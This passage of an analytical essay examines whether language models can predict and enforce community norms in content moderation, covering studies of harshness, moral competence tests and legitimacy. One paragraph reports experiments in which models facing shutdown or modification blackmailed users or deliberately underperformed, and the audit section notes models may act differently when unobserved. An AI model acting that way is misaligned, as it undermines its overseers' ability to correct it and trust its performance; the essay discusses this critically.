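Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted too much gossip and too many verbal confrontations. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models chose gossip less and confrontation more, while people still preferred restraint. The models also rarely predicted that relatives and friends might feel ashamed or guilty themselves. These feelings made up about 19% of the emotions people expected in close observers, but only 4% to 11% of those the models predicted.

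The models were not blind to social distance, since four of the six shifted towards "do nothing" for strangers. Rai and colleagues also report that the models' average F1 score for predicting sanctions fell from about 0.8 for close observers to 0.48 for strangers, but this exaggerates the problem. F1 tends to fall when the thing to detect becomes rarer. If a share *p* of observers impose a sanction, a model that predicts one every time has a precision of *p*, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of

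2*p* / (1 + *p*).

That is 0.88 if 78% of close observers react and 0.57 if 40% of strangers do. A model that doesn't account for social distance would therefore show a similar decline. The excess of gossip and confrontation is better evidence.

This finding fits the argument from participation rather well. Rai and colleagues suggest that training text overrepresents outrage, because people write about remarks that start rows and seldom about those they let pass. They also suggest that companies' later training may reward decisive answers and open condemnation, in which case the models' harshness comes partly from their developers. The study can't separate these causes, because it tested only models that had already had this later training. It also compared the models with what Americans expect observers to do, not with what observers actually do. People tend to overestimate how much others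 punish, so the models may be even further from real behaviour than from those expectations.

A moderator with this bias would remove remarks that members would have ignored. Rai and colleagues also warn that people who ask a model how others will react may come to believe their community is more punitive than it is. Norms depend on what people expect of each other, so if enough people held this mistaken belief, the norm could change.

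### A test that would decide between the views

Some failures suggest that models' knowledge of norms is tied to familiar wording. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings then resembled people's significantly less, though some models were affected much more than others. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) reports that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Neither experiment involved a new norm, so the results don't rule out that a model sensitive to wording could still learn a community's latest custom from a few examples.

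A better test would use a community whose norm arose after the model's training and appears in no public text. Researchers would give the model and a group of human newcomers the same 50 past posts, with members' reactions, and ask both to judge new ones. The newcomers would then take part in the community for a month, while the model received a transcript of everything they read, wrote and got in reply. Afterwards, both would make a second round of judgements.

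| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Model and newcomers do equally well in both rounds | The record of participation is enough |
| They start level, but the newcomers pull ahead | Taking part teaches something the transcript leaves out |
| The model is behind from the start | The model learns less from the same examples |

Without the newcomers, a model's failure on an unwritten norm might only show that the norm is hard for any outsider, as Korean politics was for the moderators from Indonesia and Germany.

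The evidence is mixed. Past decisions from the same forum improved Jev's judgements on Reddit, so some failures come from a lack of examples rather than a lack of social life. But Laya gained little from the same kind of help, and GPT-5.5 hardly improved when given information about a group's norms.

### Right answers and right reasons

A model could pass this test by relying on an accidental feature of the posts. In 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, including the philosopher Joshua May, published a proposal in *Nature* for detecting this (described in UAB Reporter, 2026). The proposal distinguishes moral performance, which means producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means producing them because of morally relevant considerations. A model that allows the club's greeting because the two men are friends shows some competence, but one that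 allows it because posts about football are usually harmless shows only performance, and will also allow a real threat sent to a referee.

The researchers identify three obstacles to testing competence. One, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. Training data includes the standard moral puzzles and commentary on them, so the researchers want questions that can't have appeared there, such as one involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want to repeat each question in different words and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

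Another obstacle is that morality depends on many details at once. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A good test would therefore vary both relevant and irrelevant details. The verdict on "watch your back tonight, you old bastard" should change if the sender is a stranger instead of a brother, but not if the day changes. Claude Haiku 5.5 has failed such a test: it labelled a friendly reading recommendation toxic when the text used "you" but not when it used "they".

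The remaining obstacle is pluralism, by which the researchers mean, according to UAB Reporter, that morality varies between cultures and areas of life. They suggest a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes the problem differently, as models answering from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable one. Moderation involves both problems, since a model has to apply different standards in different communities but keep to one standard within a case. Pluralism also complicates the test itself, because someone has to decide which details are relevant, and the annotators of reclaimed slurs disagreed about that.

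May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but the evidence is mixed. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that models can identify morally relevant facts and weigh moral considerations at least as well as human experts, which counts heavily against the view that models only guess at verdicts. However, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that tests rely too heavily on scenarios that highlight the moral features in advance, and seldom check whether a model recognises that it needs more information. A moderator who has only the text of the club's greeting needs that ability. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), models matched people's judgements of dilemmas on which most people agreed, but on divisive dilemmas they captured the range of opinion poorly and drew on fewer values than people did. A model may therefore reason well about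 a fully described case and still explain poorly why a community is divided.

### Knowing a norm and acting on it

Tests of norm prediction measure how well a model predicts what people would say about some behaviour. A system's decisions also depend on its instructions and on what its training rewarded, and a company usually controls both. The system can therefore represent a community's values accurately and still apply its developer's policy.

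The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström raises this point in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, the blog post that praised the American experiment on everyday behaviour. He criticises the researchers' popular account of their work for blurring the difference between knowing norms and being inclined to follow them. The experiment measured only knowledge. He points to other experiments in which models facing modification or shutdown blackmailed their users or deliberately underperformed, and he has little doubt that the models knew this was against social norms.

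For AI alignment, he thinks it is probably right that a superintelligent system would, by default, know human norms without being inclined to obey them. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison with the examinations of imperial China, which promoted officials for writing convincing essays on Confucian ethics. The examinations selected people who could work out what the examiners wanted to hear, and some of those people presumably governed badly. On this view, predicting norms accurately removes one possible cause of misalignment, ignorance of what people find acceptable, but does not determine what a system will do with the knowledge.

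A model's own opinion can also differ from its prediction of what most people think in a survey. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *Empirically evaluating commonsense intelligence in large language models with large-scale human judgments*, asked 34 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and whether most people would. Claude 3 Opus disagreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree. Such differences seem to have been limited, since most models were about as good at agreeing with the majority as at predicting it. But these were old models answering harmless survey questions, not enforcing rules.

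The best reply is that a moderation system's decisions matter more than its motives, and a platform can check the decisions. An examiner in imperial China saw one essay, but a platform can audit thousands of ordinary removals. It can also ask a model both whether the community's members would accept a post and whether to remove it. Suppose it does this for 100 posts that the members do accept.

| Model's prediction | Posts kept | Posts removed |
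|---|---|---|
| Members would accept the post | 65 | 25 |
| Members would object | 2 | 8 |

By the community's standard, all 33 removals are wrong. Better knowledge of the norm could prevent at most eight of them, because the other 25 come from the policy or the model's training. The audit assumes that the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested, so the platform should use ordinary posts and not announce the test.

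Some of the 25 removals might be deliberate and even right, since members of a racist forum may welcome abuse that no decent platform would carry. CoPE's designers had good reason to train it to follow the written policy over its own impressions, because a company that publishes a rule should be able to rely on it. But it is wrong to present such a decision as the community's own judgement.

The audit's two questions also matter for systems that look for moral problems in general. Kozminski University's *Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?* describes research by Alina Landowska and Maciej Skórski in which three models ranked among the top quarter of annotators at spotting themes such as harm or betrayal. The models missed these themes two to four times less often than people did, but sometimes detected one where most people would not. The university's article presents this as the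 safer kind of error. That view is reasonable for a system that only alerts a reader, but if the system also removes what it flags, each false alarm silences someone. The researchers stress that detecting moral themes doesn't mean that a model has values.

### Accuracy and legitimacy

The argument from authority grants that the system is accurate and also acts on what it knows:

1. Removing a post is an exercise of power over its author, as well as a judgement about the post.
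2. People subject to such power are owed reasons, a way to contest the decision and someone who answers for it.
3. A correct prediction of what the community thinks provides none of these.

Someone who could forecast every jury's verdict would still have no right to send anyone to prison.

Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, accepts this reasoning and argues that moderation should aim for legitimacy more than accuracy. In easy cases, such as obvious spam, he thinks legitimacy mostly requires correct, fast and transparent decisions. In hard cases, it depends on the quality of the reasons and whether users can take part in the process. He compares these cases to free speech cases at the US Supreme Court, where at least one justice dissented in 26 of the 43 decided over 20 years. Nobody can check such rulings against an agreed answer, so people's acceptance of them has to rest on the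 arguments and the procedure.

As with reclaimed slurs, some of Huang's hard cases only lack context, while others involve real disagreement. An American may read "William is such a Cheesehead" as a friendly name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, and a Dutch reader may read it as a wartime slur, but a moderator can settle the meaning by learning who said it to whom. No such fact would settle whether Facebook should allow the photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook removed it under its ban on child nudity, then restored it for its historical importance. Accuracy therefore still matters in many hard cases, because good reasons can't make up for a factual mistake such as getting William's nationality wrong.

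For Huang, legitimacy also depends on who bears the errors, so even a very low average error rate would not be enough if most errors fell on minorities.

In *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable*, the sociologist Tarleton Gillespie (2018) argues that platforms should not, and perhaps cannot, automate moderation decisions, which he describes as "judgments of value, meaning, importance, and offense". In many cases, he writes, there is no right answer except in relation to particular people, communities or nations that have debated their standards, and those standards keep shifting. Better models have weakened the case that platforms can't automate these judgments, at least for familiar norms, but not the case that they shouldn't, because predicting how a debate will end doesn't give anyone a say in it.

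### The comparison with human reviewers

An obvious reply is that the people whom models replace also have little of this authority. By Gillespie's own account, contractors often have seconds for each complaint, their employers often rate them on speed, and they usually see posts out of context. Huang puts the average at 10 to 30 seconds per item. According to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*, Dave Willner, one of CoPE's makers, called outsourced moderators ineffective because they are typically badly paid, poorly trained and traumatised by what they see.

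Models may even be better than human moderators at giving reasons. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* reports Willner's view that human moderators often can't explain their decisions, whereas a language model can cite the clause of the policy it applied. A model's reasoning once changed his mind about a case. Willner has a stake in the technology, but the post of reclaimed Arabic words supports his view, since Meta's moderators reviewed it five times without recording their reasons. Huang gives language models and ordinary reviewers the same ratings in hard cases: medium for justification and high for user participation. He rates experts higher on justification but lower on participation, because there are too few of them to hear everyone. These ratings are his assessments, not measurements.

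An explanation is useful for an appeal only if it gives the real grounds for the decision. Huang counts it as an advantage that models can write good explanations for decisions people have already made. But a model that can do this could probably write a good explanation for the opposite decision too. The person appealing would then be arguing against a reason that had no influence on the outcome. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as in effect running on "rules by the millions", vast networks of tiny rules that escape ordinary regulatory oversight. The clause cited in a model's explanation may be only loosely related to those rules. A platform could test an explanation by changing the fact it relies on. If the explanation for removing a greeting is that the two men were strangers, the model should restore the greeting when given the information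 that they are brothers.

People's willingness to accept a decision is a poor substitute for such tests. *A moral Turing test* found that participants were less likely to agree with a moral judgement if they believed an AI had produced it, whether or not one had. Yet they showed no overall preference for justifications written by people, and in particularly difficult scenarios they preferred the AI's. A platform could therefore get more users to agree with its decisions by hiding the AI's role, but users who wanted to contest a decision would then know less about how it was made.

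How much authority a community loses to a model depends on whom the model replaces. The football club loses little if a model replaces a contractor who applies Meta's rules from another country, as long as the model is at least as accurate and someone still hears appeals. The contractor doesn't answer to the club, and Meta is responsible for both the contractor and the model. A forum on Reddit loses more when a model replaces a volunteer moderator, because members can argue with someone who belongs to the forum, and their arguments can change how the forum applies its rules. A model that predicted the moderator's decisions perfectly would reproduce the results of earlier arguments, but new arguments wouldn't change its decisions.

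A community could also give a model some of its authority. The football club's members might vote to let a model check their group chat, write an exception for the greeting, choose a member to hear appeals and keep the right to switch the model off. The model's decisions would then deserve more respect than those of a more accurate model that the members had no say in. Gillespie doubts that such self-government can work across a platform with a billion users, who form many overlapping communities with conflicting values. Self-government is more realistic in a single forum or group chat, but even there a majority can adopt a model that treats some members badly, and those members would need someone outside the group to hear their appeal.
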